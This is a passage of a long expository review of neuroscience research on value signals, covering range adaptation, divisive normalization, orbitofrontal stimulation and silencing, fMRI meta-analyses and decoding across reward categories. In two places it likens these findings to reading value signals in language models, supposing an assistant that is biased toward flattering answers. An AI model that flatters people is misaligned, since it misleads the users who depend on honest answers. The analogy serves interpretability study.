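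Range adaptation could also explain the 1999 result, since apple is at the top of the range when the alternative is cereal and at the bottom when the alternative is raisins. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai favor this interpretation. Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to say that the neurons signal a relative preference, which they do not count as a value. With only two foods in a block, the better one is always at the top of the range, so both interpretations predict the same firing and the 1999 data can't distinguish them.

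Recordings with several amounts of juice give some support to range adaptation. In one of Rustichini and colleagues' sessions, the monkey was offered one unit of juice A on 68% of trials, and zero, two or three units on the rest. Across 447 responses from many such sessions, firing on average rose in nearly a straight line with the amount offered. If neurons had signaled how an offer ranked among recent offers, most of the change in firing in the example session would have come between zero and one unit.

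### Why the monkeys' choices don't shift

If the brain compared raw firing rates, range adaptation would badly distort its choices. Suppose offers of juice A run from 0 to 2 units and offers of juice B from 0 to 5. One unit of A is halfway up its range, so it produces the same firing as 2.5 units of B. If the experimenter raises the largest offer of B to 10, one unit of A matches 5 units of B. The experimenter could therefore set the exchange rate between the two juices by changing the largest offer.

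Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions by doubling or halving the range of one juice partway through. If the monkeys had compared raw firing rates, the exchange rate between the juices should have differed twofold between the two halves, but the average ratio was 1.006.

So something between the value neurons and the choice must correct for the range. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that the connections from the value neurons to later cells become stronger or weaker to compensate. If they are right, a decoder that reads only the value neurons misses this correction, so its readings can change even when the monkey's preferences stay the same.

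### Divisive normalization and the third option

Range adaptation depends on what the chooser has encountered recently. A second proposal, divisive normalization, concerns the options that are present right now. In a simple version, which *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* describes, the brain divides the value of each option by the sum of the values of all the options:

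rᵢ = R × vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here rᵢ is the firing rate for option *i*, vᵢ is its value, and *R* is the total firing that the options share. With *R* at 100 spikes a second, two options worth 10 and 8 would produce the following firing on their own and next to a third option:

| Values present | Firing for the 10 | Firing for the 8 | Gap | Chance of ranking the 10 above the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
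| 10 and 8 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 87% |
| 10, 8 and 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 84% |
| 10, 8 and 7 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 79% |

The last column assumes that random noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 10 spikes a second. The third option is worse than the other two, so a rational chooser should ignore it. But as its value rises, the gap between the better two shrinks, and noise can more easily reverse their order.

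Louie and colleagues applied this idea to choice in 2013. Several studies have reported the predicted effect, in which people and animals chose the best option less often relative to the second best as the third option became more valuable. But in 2014 Chau and colleagues reported the opposite effect. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* reports that attempts to replicate their finding failed and produced effects opposite to theirs.

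Divisive normalization specifically predicts a change in how often people choose the best option relative to the second best. The evidence for that change was weak, although this result at first looked like support for the theory. The effect on absolute accuracy, meaning how often people chose the best option out of all trials, was clearer. The replication paper attributes this effect to attention. In its account, a valuable distractor attracts attention, so people decide more slowly, miss the deadline more often and sometimes choose the distractor, but they don't get worse at telling the other two options apart.

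The dispute is still open, and *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* finds little consensus even on whether a third option makes decisions better or worse. If value signals shrink as the formula predicts, a decoder should scale its readings back up whenever a third option appears. If the third option only diverts attention, that correction would overstate the value of every option on the screen.

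Context can also affect values while people are still learning them. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, 98 people in two experiments learned the values of three options and then estimated them. When the worst option was more valuable, people gave lower estimates for the two better ones. They gave these estimates before the choice phase, so difficulty comparing options at the moment of choice can't fully explain the effect.

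### Human recordings of present and past value

Electrodes inside human brains have picked up both the value of the current option and traces of earlier ones. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied 20 epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. The patients saw one snack at a time and stated the most they would pay for it, in an auction whose rules reward honest bids. The researchers recorded fast electrical activity at 166 electrode contacts in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). Each contact picks up the combined activity of many neurons.

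About 29% of the contacts carried a significant value signal. Of these, 52% tracked only the value of the snack on the screen, 31% tracked only the value of the previous snack, and 17% tracked both. Average activity across the OFC rose with the value of the snack on the screen and fell with the value of the previous one. Shih and colleagues consider this consistent with divisive normalization, with the previous snack's value contributing to the divisor.

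The patients' bids shifted in the opposite direction from the average OFC signal. After a high bid, patients tended to bid more for the next snack, although the snacks came in random order. If the average signal fed directly into the bid, a good snack should have lowered the next bid. A decoder that treated this average as the patient's valuation would get the direction of the previous snack's effect wrong. But since many contacts tracked only the past or only the present, a decoder that read individual contacts could estimate the context as well as the value, and might learn to correct for the context.

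### When a loss looks better than a gain

Context can even make people favor an option that loses money over one that wins money. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015), people learned about abstract symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. In a winning pair, one symbol won 50 cents on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. In a losing pair, one symbol lost 50 cents on 25% of trials and the other on 75%.

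Afterwards, people chose between symbols from different pairs. The symbol that won a quarter of the time earned an average of 12.5 cents per trial, and the symbol that lost a quarter of the time cost an average of 12.5 cents. But across all the test choices, people picked the losing symbol more often than the winning one. This reversal appeared only when people had seen the outcomes of both symbols during learning, not just the one they chose.

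Palminteri and colleagues propose that the reversal occurs because people estimate the average value of each pair and judge every outcome against it. The winning pair averages +25 cents, so a symbol worth +12.5 is 12.5 cents below average. The losing pair averages −25 cents, so a symbol worth −12.5 is 12.5 cents above average. When they fitted this model to people's choices, the values were less extreme, at about −5 cents for the winning symbol and +5 for the losing one, but the signs were still reversed. Seeing both outcomes makes a pair's average easier to learn, which would explain why the reversal depended on seeing both.

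Hayden and Niv think people may have learned only a policy here, not values. The symbol that lost a quarter of the time was the right choice in its pair, and the symbol that won a quarter of the time was the wrong choice in its pair. In the test, people may have kept choosing the first and avoiding the second.

The test choices also conflict with the simplest form of each explanation. People chose the better symbol from the winning pair more often than the better symbol from the losing pair. If they had learned only how often to pick each symbol, the two should have been equally popular in the test, because during learning people picked the better symbol about equally often in both pairs. Complete rescaling also predicts a tie, because each of these symbols is 12.5 cents above its pair's average. Partial rescaling can produce both this preference and the reversal.

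That favors values over just a record of past choices, but it doesn't rule out every kind of policy learning. Palminteri and colleagues note that their model's key feature, relative option values, also appears in the actor-critic, where the actor chooses without computing the value of each option.

Relative values also fitted brain scans taken during learning better than absolute values did, including in the vmPFC. Late in learning, the vmPFC was more active for winning pairs than for losing pairs when people saw only the outcome of their own choice, but the researchers found no such difference when people saw both outcomes. In the second case, a decoder that relied on the overall level of vmPFC activity could have misclassified a losing pair as a winning one.

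### Putting two situations on one scale

To compare readings from two situations, a researcher needs to know how the scale differs between them. If firing rises in a straight line with value, each situation has its own baseline and slope, and two reference options are enough to find both. In the invented example, the researcher could include an option worth 0 and an option worth 4 in both sessions. In the wide session, these options would produce 0 and 10 spikes a second, which gives the new slope of 2.5. The decoder could then read every other option correctly.

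The researcher could also rely on neurons that adapt little. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that such neurons allow more stable comparisons over wide ranges, although they distinguish less well between options that are close in value.

The reference readings must also be taken at the right time, because neurons may need 10 or 20 trials to settle after the range changes, and the influence of the other options can vary even within a single look. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* studied a midbrain area that helps direct the eyes. Just after a monkey looked at a new item, the neurons' firing for a given value varied with the other options on offer. Later in the same look, it no longer varied with them when the researchers controlled for the monkey's choice.

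Reference options work only if they are worth the same to the chooser in both situations. In Rustichini and colleagues' experiment, the monkeys' exchange rates stayed the same when the range changed, so a decoder should correct for the range. In Palminteri and colleagues' experiment, people's choices changed along with the context. A decoder that converted its readings back into cents would rank the winning symbol above the losing one and mispredict what people picked. The researcher can't tell from the recordings alone which case applies, and has to offer choices that pair an option from one situation with an option from the other.

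The same applies to language models, whose preferences can shift with the persona they play. Suppose the readout for a flattering answer is lower when an assistant discusses medicine than when it discusses poetry. The bias toward flattery may be weaker in medical conversations, or the options there may just cover a wider range of values.

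## Tests of whether the value signal causes the choice

Putting all the readings on one scale doesn't show whether the brain uses the signal. *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum, 2021) cites reports of value signals from across the brain, including the cerebellum and the hypothalamus. Some of these signals may only be copies of a decision another area has already made, and recordings alone can't show which ones feed into the choice.

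Researchers interfere with the value signal and see whether choices change. They can add activity with an electric current, or remove it by silencing neurons with a drug or with light. In people, they study patients with brain damage. If adding activity to an area changes choices, the area can influence them. The brain may still have another way to make those choices, which researchers can test by checking whether they stay the same when the area is silenced or damaged.

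### Adding current to the monkey OFC

In a visual area that handles motion, neurons that respond to the same direction sit close together, so a weak current at one spot biases what a monkey reports seeing. The same method doesn't work in the OFC, where neurons for different juices are mixed together. A current there excites the cells for both juices about equally, so the two effects might cancel.

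Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, got around this by using range adaptation. Because offer value cells adapt, a few extra spikes stand for more value when the range of offers is wide:

extra value = (extra firing / full span of firing) × range of values

Suppose offers of juice A run from 0 to 8 units of value and offers of juice B from 0 to 4, and the current raises the activity of both groups of cells by 5% of their full range. Juice A then gains 0.4 units of value and juice B only 0.2. If one A was worth two B before, it should now be worth 2.2 B. Swapping the ranges should push the monkey toward B instead.

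The researchers tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys, applying 50 microamps on about half of the trials for the full second that both offers were on the screen. The shift in the exchange rate correlated with the difference between the two ranges at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the ranges accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions. This effect is modest, but it held up well against other explanations. In 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions, the researchers kept the juices and the electrode position the same and changed only the amounts on offer, and the shift tended to follow the ranges.

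Two results count against another explanation, that the current confused the monkeys and they fell back on the juice they usually chose, which was often the one with the wider range. The correlation was stronger in the 31 sessions where the monkeys split their choices about evenly than in the full set. The monkeys also responded faster during stimulation, as they normally do when the options are better.

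The result suggests that the bias comes from exciting offer value cells. Chosen juice cells don't adapt to the range, and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges whichever juice the monkey takes, so exciting either group shouldn't produce this bias. The result also fits the idea that later cells correct for the range, because the bias appears only if those cells give more weight to a spike for the wide-range juice.

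But this doesn't settle whether offer value cells carry value or only the amount of juice, because the formula would predict the same bias if a later stage converted amounts into value. Better evidence comes from monkeys that had to weigh drops of liquid against the work needed to earn them. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found 173 OFC neurons that tracked the value of the first option shown. For 100 of these, a value that combined the drops and the work explained the firing better than the drops alone, the work alone, or both as separate factors.

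### Stronger and weaker currents

Ballesta and colleagues also showed monkeys the two offers one after the other and applied stronger currents, usually 125 microamps. Stimulation during the first offer biased choices toward the second, and stimulation during the second biased choices toward the first. The current seems to have disrupted the valuation of whichever offer was on the screen. Stimulation during the second offer also made choices more variable.

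A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, so the extra variability suggests that the current disrupted the comparison. But a strong current can also affect nerve fibers that pass near the electrode on their way between other areas. The same laboratory therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamps, as *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes. Choices became more variable across 42 sessions with stimulation during the second offer, but not across 49 sessions with stimulation during the first. Response times, error rates and the exchange rate between the juices stayed the same in both cases.

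Across the two studies, the effects changed with the strength of the current:

| Current (microamps) | Bias toward the juice with the wider range | Bias toward the offer not on the screen | More variable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | No | No | Yes, during the second offer |
| 25 | Weak | No | No |
| 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 or more | No | Yes | Yes, during the second offer |

The last column is awkward for the theory that the OFC compares values, because a current of 10 microamps disrupts the comparison but 50 doesn't. The researchers speculate that very weak currents mainly excite inhibitory cells and upset the balance that the comparison needs, while medium currents excite both inhibitory and excitatory cells and preserve it. They haven't tested this. The inference that more variable choices reflect a worse comparison also depends on the current having no effect during the first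 offer, because a current that simply blurred the values should have made choices more variable then too. The researchers ran extra sessions to make sure they hadn't missed such an effect.

The stimulation experiments are good evidence that OFC activity can influence a monkey's current choice, and reasonable evidence that the OFC helps compare values. They don't establish whether other areas also compare values.

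### Silencing the OFC

Setogawa and colleagues also tested whether their monkeys needed the OFC to choose. They injected area 13 on both sides of the brain with a drug that silences neurons. The two monkeys then chose the worse option more often when the options were close in value, but about as often as before when one was clearly better. They also took longer to decide.

Kuwabara and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they silenced the OFC in mice with optogenetics, which genetically modifies neurons so that light can switch them on or off. They report that the exchange rate between juices shifted erratically and that choices became more variable. The mice fell back on simple habits, such as taking the same juice as last time or licking on the same side.

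Experiments in rats gave nearly the opposite result. Geoffrey Schoenbaum's group at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) trained rats to choose between two kinds of food pellet by touching symbols on screens. Each symbol's shape showed the kind of pellet, and its number of segments showed how many the rat would get. Silencing the lateral OFC in well-trained rats changed neither their preferences nor the consistency of their choices. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) reported the same null result for the medial OFC. Silencing the medial OFC did disrupt the same rats' behavior in a different task, so the method was working.

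The group then let rats eat one kind of pellet before the session (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2019, *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*). Rats normally choose that pellet more often afterward if it is their favorite and less often otherwise. Silencing the OFC eliminated this pattern.

*Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference* (Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect with new combinations of familiar foods. The rats had eaten both pellets many times but had never had to choose between them. If the researchers silenced the lateral OFC when the rats first met the new pair, the rats took longer to settle on a stable preference. Silencing had no effect once a pair was familiar. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the OFC mainly represents how a task is structured, and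 that value is only one product of this.

### A value signal for learning

A value signal can also shape behavior through learning, without entering the current choice, like the critic in the actor-critic scheme. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, argue that the signal in rat OFC works this way. In most tasks, animals choose between the same items they learn about, so it is hard to tell whether a value signal is used for learning or for choice. Miller and colleagues used a two-step task to separate the two roles.

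A rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice port lights up the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and the other does the reverse. The rat then has to go to the lit port, where it may get water. At any given time, one outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these odds swap without warning. The rat therefore learns the values of the outcome ports from experience and uses them to work out which choice port is better.

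The researchers estimated both sets of values by fitting a learning model to each rat's behavior. They examined 477 recordings of single neurons or small clusters of neurons from six rats. When the rat reached the outcome port, 36% of the recordings tracked that port's value, while only 7% tracked the difference in value between the two choice ports.

In nine other rats, Miller and colleagues silenced the OFC with light on some trials. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port weakened the influence of past rewards on the next choice. Silencing it after that, up to the next choice, had no significant effect.

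The details of the deficit suggest what the signal was for. In a simple learning model, with weights picked for illustration, the rat updates a port's value like this:

new estimate = 0.6 × old estimate + 0.4 × latest reward

The old estimate summarizes all the earlier trials, so if silencing the OFC degrades it during the update, earlier rewards should lose influence but the latest one should not. Miller and colleagues found that the latest reward counted about as much as usual, while the rewards from the two trials before it counted for less. If silencing had made the rats worse at choosing, all past rewards should have lost influence.

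The signal therefore seems to supply an expectation to a learning process that takes place elsewhere in the brain.

### Choices after damage to the human vmPFC

Most of the evidence in humans comes from patients with damage to the vmPFC. One patient, known as EVR, could spend hours deciding where to eat. EVR would compare menus and seating plans, drive to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still be unable to choose.

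Studies of groups of patients find much milder problems. According to the review *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), patients readily make everyday choices in the laboratory. In some studies they contradict themselves more often than healthy people, but the effects are small and don't always appear. Their preferences vary more from one occasion to the next but are not fundamentally circular. Patients also report normal pleasure when they win money in a gambling task.

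Patients have more trouble when values change. They are consistently slow to adjust when a cue stops predicting a reward. After eating their fill of one food, they keep choosing the cues that lead to it, much like the rats that no longer adjusted their choices after a meal.

Brain damage can also change which information contributes to a value. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) describes patients who gave less weight than other people to how competent political candidates seemed, but about the usual weight to how attractive they were. In another experiment, patients chose between artificial objects with several features. They chose correctly when each feature added a fixed amount to an object's value, but had difficulty when the value depended on a combination of two features, the way salt improves caramel but might ruin a fruit salad.

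The human evidence therefore supports the idea that the vmPFC helps build and update values more than the idea that every choice is made there. The evidence probably understates the area's role, because most of the patients had damage on only one side and the healthy side may have compensated. The samples are also small, and tumors, strokes and injuries damage different neighboring tissue.

### Why the experiments disagree

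A simple difference between primates and rodents can't explain these results, because the results also differ between mice and rats. The kind of choice doesn't explain them either. The NIDA rats chose between different foods without the OFC, and Setogawa and colleagues' monkeys needed it to choose between amounts of the same liquid. Both findings conflict with some researchers' proposal that the OFC matters only for choices between different kinds of goods, though that proposal would explain why Miller and colleagues' rats, which could earn only water, did not need it to choose.

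The animals' practice with the options explains more. The rat experiments compared new and familiar pairs within one task, so differences between laboratories can't account for their result. Practice might also explain why stimulation worked in monkeys. Ballesta and colleagues used many pairs of juices and varied the amounts from session to session, so the monkeys may have had to work out the exchange rate between the juices again each session. However, Setogawa and colleagues' monkeys had seen the same nine options over more than a hundred sessions, and silencing area 13 still made their close decisions worse.

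Some of the disagreement may come from treating the OFC as one area. In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, researchers silenced areas 13 and 11 separately in five monkeys, before or after the monkeys had eaten their fill of a food, and concluded that updating a value and using it to select a goal depend on different areas. The match between species is also uncertain. According to *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, learning which choice led to which reward in macaques and people depends on a region at the outer edge of the OFC, not on areas 11 and 13. Miller and colleagues suggest that the rodent OFC may perform the functions of both regions, in which case their learning signal may not correspond to the value neurons in monkeys.

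The methods differ too. Zhou and colleagues point out that stimulation activates the OFC artificially, which doesn't show that animals need it. But an area can contribute to choices even if the brain can compensate for its loss. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists several other areas that represent value and influence choices, and any of them could take over.

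Miller and colleagues suggest that the OFC may help whenever an animal has to revise what it is going to do, which could reconcile many of the findings. In their own task, the revision happens between trials and looks like learning. A monkey that sees a new pair of offers revises its plan just before choosing, which looks like deliberation. A well-practiced rat has nothing to revise, so it can do without the OFC. If language models work in a similar way, removing a value signal might not change an assistant's answers to routine questions, even if that signal determines whether the assistant is honest or flattering in an unfamiliar conversation.

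## Brain scans of people valuing food, money and other goods

The monkeys in these experiments chose between drinks or other small rewards. People routinely compare things that have much less in common, such as a takeaway dinner and a cinema ticket. In *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009) used fMRI to look for a brain area that tracks the value of such different things. They scanned people making real purchasing decisions about snacks, gambles for money, and non-food consumer goods ("trinkets").

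The researchers measured how much each person would pay for an item with the same kind of auction they used with the epilepsy patients. The person states a bid, and then a random draw sets the price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the person buys the item at that price, which may be below the bid. If a snack is worth $3 to someone, the best bid is $3, because someone who bids $4 might have to pay $4, and someone who bids $1 might miss the chance to buy it for $2.

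In each category, activity in the vmPFC rose with the amount people were willing to pay, and one area within the vmPFC showed this pattern for all three categories. The review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) adds that people's choices in the scanner matched their bids, and that this overlap did not depend on the reference option they compared the items with.

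Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, reported a meta-analysis that pointed to part of the vmPFC and the neighboring OFC as the main place where the brain represents value on a common scale. They start from the economic theory that people choose *as if* they placed all rewards on one scale, and propose that a few brain areas actually place them on one. This turns the common currency from an axiomatic claim about choices into a mechanistic claim about the brain, which overlapping activity on a scan is not enough to establish. They also suggest that the signal could be used to measure preferences.

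### What 206 studies have in common

*The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013), a later, much larger meta-analysis, combined 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. The rewards and penalties included money, drinks, smells, music and social feedback. For each study, the researchers mapped the points where activity changed most clearly with value, then looked for places where points from different studies clustered.

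The following table shows how many studies reported at least one such point in the vmPFC:

| Type of result | Studies with a point in the vmPFC | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Activity rises with value | 112 of 200 | 56% |
| Activity falls with value | 12 of 77 | 16% |
| Rises with value while people evaluate options | 22 of 27 | 81% |
| Rises with value when people receive the outcome | 72 of 140 | 51% |
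| Rises with value when people receive money | 46 of 82 | 56% |
| Rises with value when people receive drinks, smells, music or similar rewards | 17 of 33 | 52% |

Only the vmPFC and the ventral (lower) striatum met all of Bartra and colleagues' criteria for a general value signal. Activity had to rise with value more consistently than it fell, both when people made decisions and when they received outcomes, and for money as well as for rewards that people enjoy directly.

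These percentages show how consistently studies found an effect in the same place, not how strong the effect was. They are also less affected by journals' tendency to publish positive results, which inflates estimates of an effect's size but is less likely to change where it appears.

A more serious problem is that a value signal can look just like arousal. If every option is pleasant, the best ones are also the most exciting. Rangel and Clithero, in *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice*, cite an experiment in which even the activity of neck and jaw muscles correlated with value, though these muscles aren't thought to compute it. They recommend including unpleasant options as well, because a value signal should be lowest for a large loss and highest for a large gain, while arousal should be high for both.

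The anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal lobe, failed this test in the meta-analysis because its activity increased with both larger gains and larger losses. The striatum showed a mixture of the two patterns. The vmPFC looked more like a true value signal, but the evidence for losses was limited. Only 37 studies compared penalties of different sizes, and they showed no area where activity reliably rose as penalties got smaller. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) tested the difference directly in 18 people. Activity in the vmPFC followed value but not salience, meaning how important an outcome was, whether good or bad. Activity in the ventral striatum followed both.

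Later work has mostly pointed to the same two areas. *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis limited to 24 studies that used the auction, which excludes many effects of simply enjoying a reward. It again found the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, along with areas further to the side of the frontal lobe. In *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* (2019), the significant overlap between goods bought for pleasure and goods bought for use was in the ventral striatum.

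The vmPFC is also active for reasons that may have little to do with the options. *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) found that its central part belongs both to the value network and to the default mode network, a set of areas that become more active when people are not busy with a task. An easy choice might therefore raise vmPFC activity just because it takes less effort.

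The direction of the signal can differ between species. In *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017) scanned macaques and found that vmPFC activity fell as the value of their choices rose, the reverse of the pattern in people. A decoder that assumed the human pattern would have ranked the monkeys' options backward.

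### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Researchers analysing brain scans have to decide how to correct for head movement, how much to smooth the images and how to define an area's borders. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) measured how much these decisions matter. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles, each with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses and gave a yes-or-no answer for each.

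Four of the hypotheses concerned the vmPFC. If it tracks value, its activity should rise with the possible gain and fall with the possible loss. The experiment had two groups of participants, one with possible gains twice as large as the possible losses and one with gains and losses in the same range.

| Hypothesis about the vmPFC | Group with larger gains | Group with equal ranges |
|---|---|---|
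| Activity rises with the possible gain | 37% of teams said yes | 21% |
| Activity falls with the possible loss | 84% | 33% |

No two teams used exactly the same analysis, and a clear majority found the expected effect in only one of the four cases. This is a disappointing result for a signal that textbooks treat as well established.

But the teams disagreed less than their answers suggest. Many of them had very similar maps of brain activity before they applied a cutoff for statistical significance, and a weak effect near the cutoff can lead one team to answer "yes" and another "no". When the organizers combined all the teams' maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, since a modest effect can show up consistently across 200 studies and still be easy to miss in one of them. A single study's report of a vmPFC value signal,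 or of its absence, is therefore less reliable than its statistics imply.

### Overlap without a shared code

A voxel in the vmPFC that responds to the value of both food and trinkets could contain neurons that each respond to both, or some that respond only to food and others that respond only to trinkets. The voxel would look the same in either case. The second possibility is realistic, because offer value cells for different juices sit side by side in the monkey OFC. A scan of those cells would show overlapping value signals for apple and grape juice, although no offer value cell tracks both.

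Researchers can learn more from the pattern of activity across many voxels. Suppose valuable food raises activity by 3 units in voxel A and 1 unit in voxel B, while valuable trinkets raise it by 1 unit in A and 3 in B. The average rises by 2 units in both cases, so a standard analysis finds overlap. If the researchers subtract this average, A is higher than B for valuable food but lower than B for valuable trinkets, so a classifier trained on the food pattern would get the trinkets' values backward. But if food and trinkets share a code, a classifier trained on one should also work on the other.

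Researchers in Dublin ran this test on 13 people, who bid up to €4 for each of 120 snacks, trinkets and sums of money. A winning bid bought only an 80% chance of getting the item, so that the value of a sum of money wouldn't be obvious. The researchers removed the ordinary value signal from the data, divided each category into items with high and low bids, and trained a classifier to tell high from low. In an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, above the OFC, a classifier trained on any one category also worked on the other two.

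Lower down, in the part of the OFC nearest the midline, the classifier predicted value only within a category. It worked for food toward the back of this region and for trinkets toward the front. The researchers found no such separate code for money, possibly because money is useful only for what it buys, so the brain may not need a special way of valuing it. Patterns in the central OFC also revealed which category an item belonged to, regardless of its value.

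The evidence for the shared code is fairly good for such a small group. People bid zero by not pressing a button, so the classifier might have detected whether they were preparing to press one. When the researchers excluded the zero bids, the result was weaker and no longer statistically significant. However, they found the same shared code in the data from Chib and colleagues' experiment, in which people responded on every trial.

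The category-specific codes are less certain. The researchers classified an area as specific to food if decoding worked within food but failed across categories. A shared code with a weak signal could produce the same result, because decoding across categories is usually harder.

*Value Signals in the Prefrontal Cortex Predict Individual Preferences across Reward Categories* (Gross, Woelbert and colleagues, 2014) tested more distant categories by asking people to imagine the pleasure they would get from snacks and from activities such as playing sports or going out for drinks. A classifier trained on the brain patterns for snacks predicted preferences among the activities, and one trained on the patterns for activities predicted preferences among the snacks. A classifier trained on other people could also predict one person's preferences, which suggests that different people's brains encode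 value in partly the same way.

Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, varied how people learned about an option instead of what it was. In the scanner, 26 people chose between a sure 10 shekels and a lottery, which they either read on a screen or heard through headphones. The researchers estimated each person's attitude to risk from their choices and used it to calculate the lottery's subjective value:

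subjective value = probability × amount^α

For a person with α = 1, a 45% chance of 45 shekels has a value of about 20, twice the value of the sure 10 shekels. For a cautious person with α = 0.5, the lottery has a value of 3.0 and the sure amount 3.2, so this person should slightly prefer the sure amount.

A classifier trained on lotteries that people saw could decode the value of lotteries that they heard, and vice versa. Visual and auditory areas also carried value signals, but only for lotteries presented in the matching sense. The shared signal in the vmPFC is therefore not a response to particular sights or sounds. It could still partly reflect the size of the numbers, since people saw and heard the same amounts and probabilities.

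A classifier that works across categories doesn't completely solve the problem of mixed neurons either. If food neurons and trinket neurons were mixed in the same proportions in every voxel, the two kinds of value would produce the same pattern, and the classifier would work even if no neuron responded to both. Only recordings from individual neurons could rule this out.

The shared signal may not cover every kind of value. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, describe an experiment in which people rated how much they liked activities such as eating an apple, and how important they found principles such as correcting injustice. Liking engaged the vmPFC and other areas of the usual value network. Judgments about principles produced more activity in the upper part of the striatum and in another part of the medial frontal lobe that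 often responds when people think about themselves. Brosch and Sander note that this finding needs replication. They also cite experiments in which the usual value areas responded to charitable donations, so principles may still influence the shared signal when people have to act on them. But a decoder trained on snacks and gadgets may not reliably detect what people believe is right.

### One scale, or one currency

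The classifiers' success also does not show whether different goods share a scale. In the Dublin experiment, "high" meant high for that category. People bid less on average for snacks than for trinkets, so a snack could count as high with a lower bid than a trinket needed. If the neurons adapted separately to each category, as monkey neurons adapt to the range of juice on offer, the best snack and the best trinket could produce the same pattern even if the trinket was worth twice as much. The classifier would still work, but it could not predict which of the two a person would choose.

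To test for a common scale, researchers need to compare the signal with the rate at which people trade one good for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) cites an experiment in which activity toward the back of the vmPFC and OFC tracked the rate at which people traded money for looking at attractive faces. This is stronger evidence for a common currency than overlap or cross-category decoding, although the paper questions whether all values are commensurable.

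Rolls takes an intermediate position in the 2025 encyclopedia article. In this account, OFC signals for different rewards share a scale, but the OFC does not convert them into a common currency, and the choice happens at a later stage, in the vmPFC. Neurons for chocolate and for a warm bath would use the same range of firing rates, so the brain could compare the two rewards, but each group would still signal the value of its own reward.

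Part of this disagreement is about what "common currency" means. If it means any single scale for comparing unlike options, Rolls accepts one, but he rejects a further signal that represents value alone, without the identity of the reward. Representing value and identity together is useful because a value of 7 alone wouldn't specify what to reach for.

The monkey recordings only partly fit this account. Each offer value cell tracks one juice, as the account predicts. But chosen value cells, also in the OFC, respond equally to different juices of equal value, which looks much like a converted signal. If these cells only signal the result of a choice, the comparison could still work as Rolls describes. The human scans don't settle this, because the shared code that the Dublin researchers found lies above the OFC, in an area that could either receive converted values or convert them itself.

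If the brain converts the values of different rewards into a common signal, a decoder trained on a few kinds of reward should extend to new kinds. If the brain only keeps separate values on matching scales, the decoder needs training data for each kind of reward and may not detect the value of kinds it wasn't trained on.

### When people have to pick the worst item

In almost all of these experiments, people were trying to get what they liked best, so the most rewarding option was also the one that best fitted their goal. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates of value-based decision-making* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated the two by asking people to choose the best item from a set of products on some trials and the worst on others. An item's reward value stayed the same, but its goal congruency, meaning how well it fitted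 the current instruction, reversed.

People decided faster when the products were good overall if they had to pick the best one, and when the products were bad overall if they had to pick the worst. Activity in the value network also followed goal congruency, meaning how well the products suited the goal, much more than reward. Much of what earlier experiments had interpreted as a reward signal may therefore have been a signal of how well an option suited the task, though the researchers did find separate signals that followed reward.

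Suppose a decoder has learned from "pick the best" trials to estimate how much a person likes a product on a scale from 0 to 10. If it relies entirely on goal congruency, its estimates will be right as long as the instruction stays the same. Under "pick the worst", they will reverse:

| Product | How much the person likes it | Estimate under "pick the best" | Estimate under "pick the worst" |
|---|---|---|---|
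| Headphones | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Backpack | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Mug | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Stapler | 1 | 1 | 9 |

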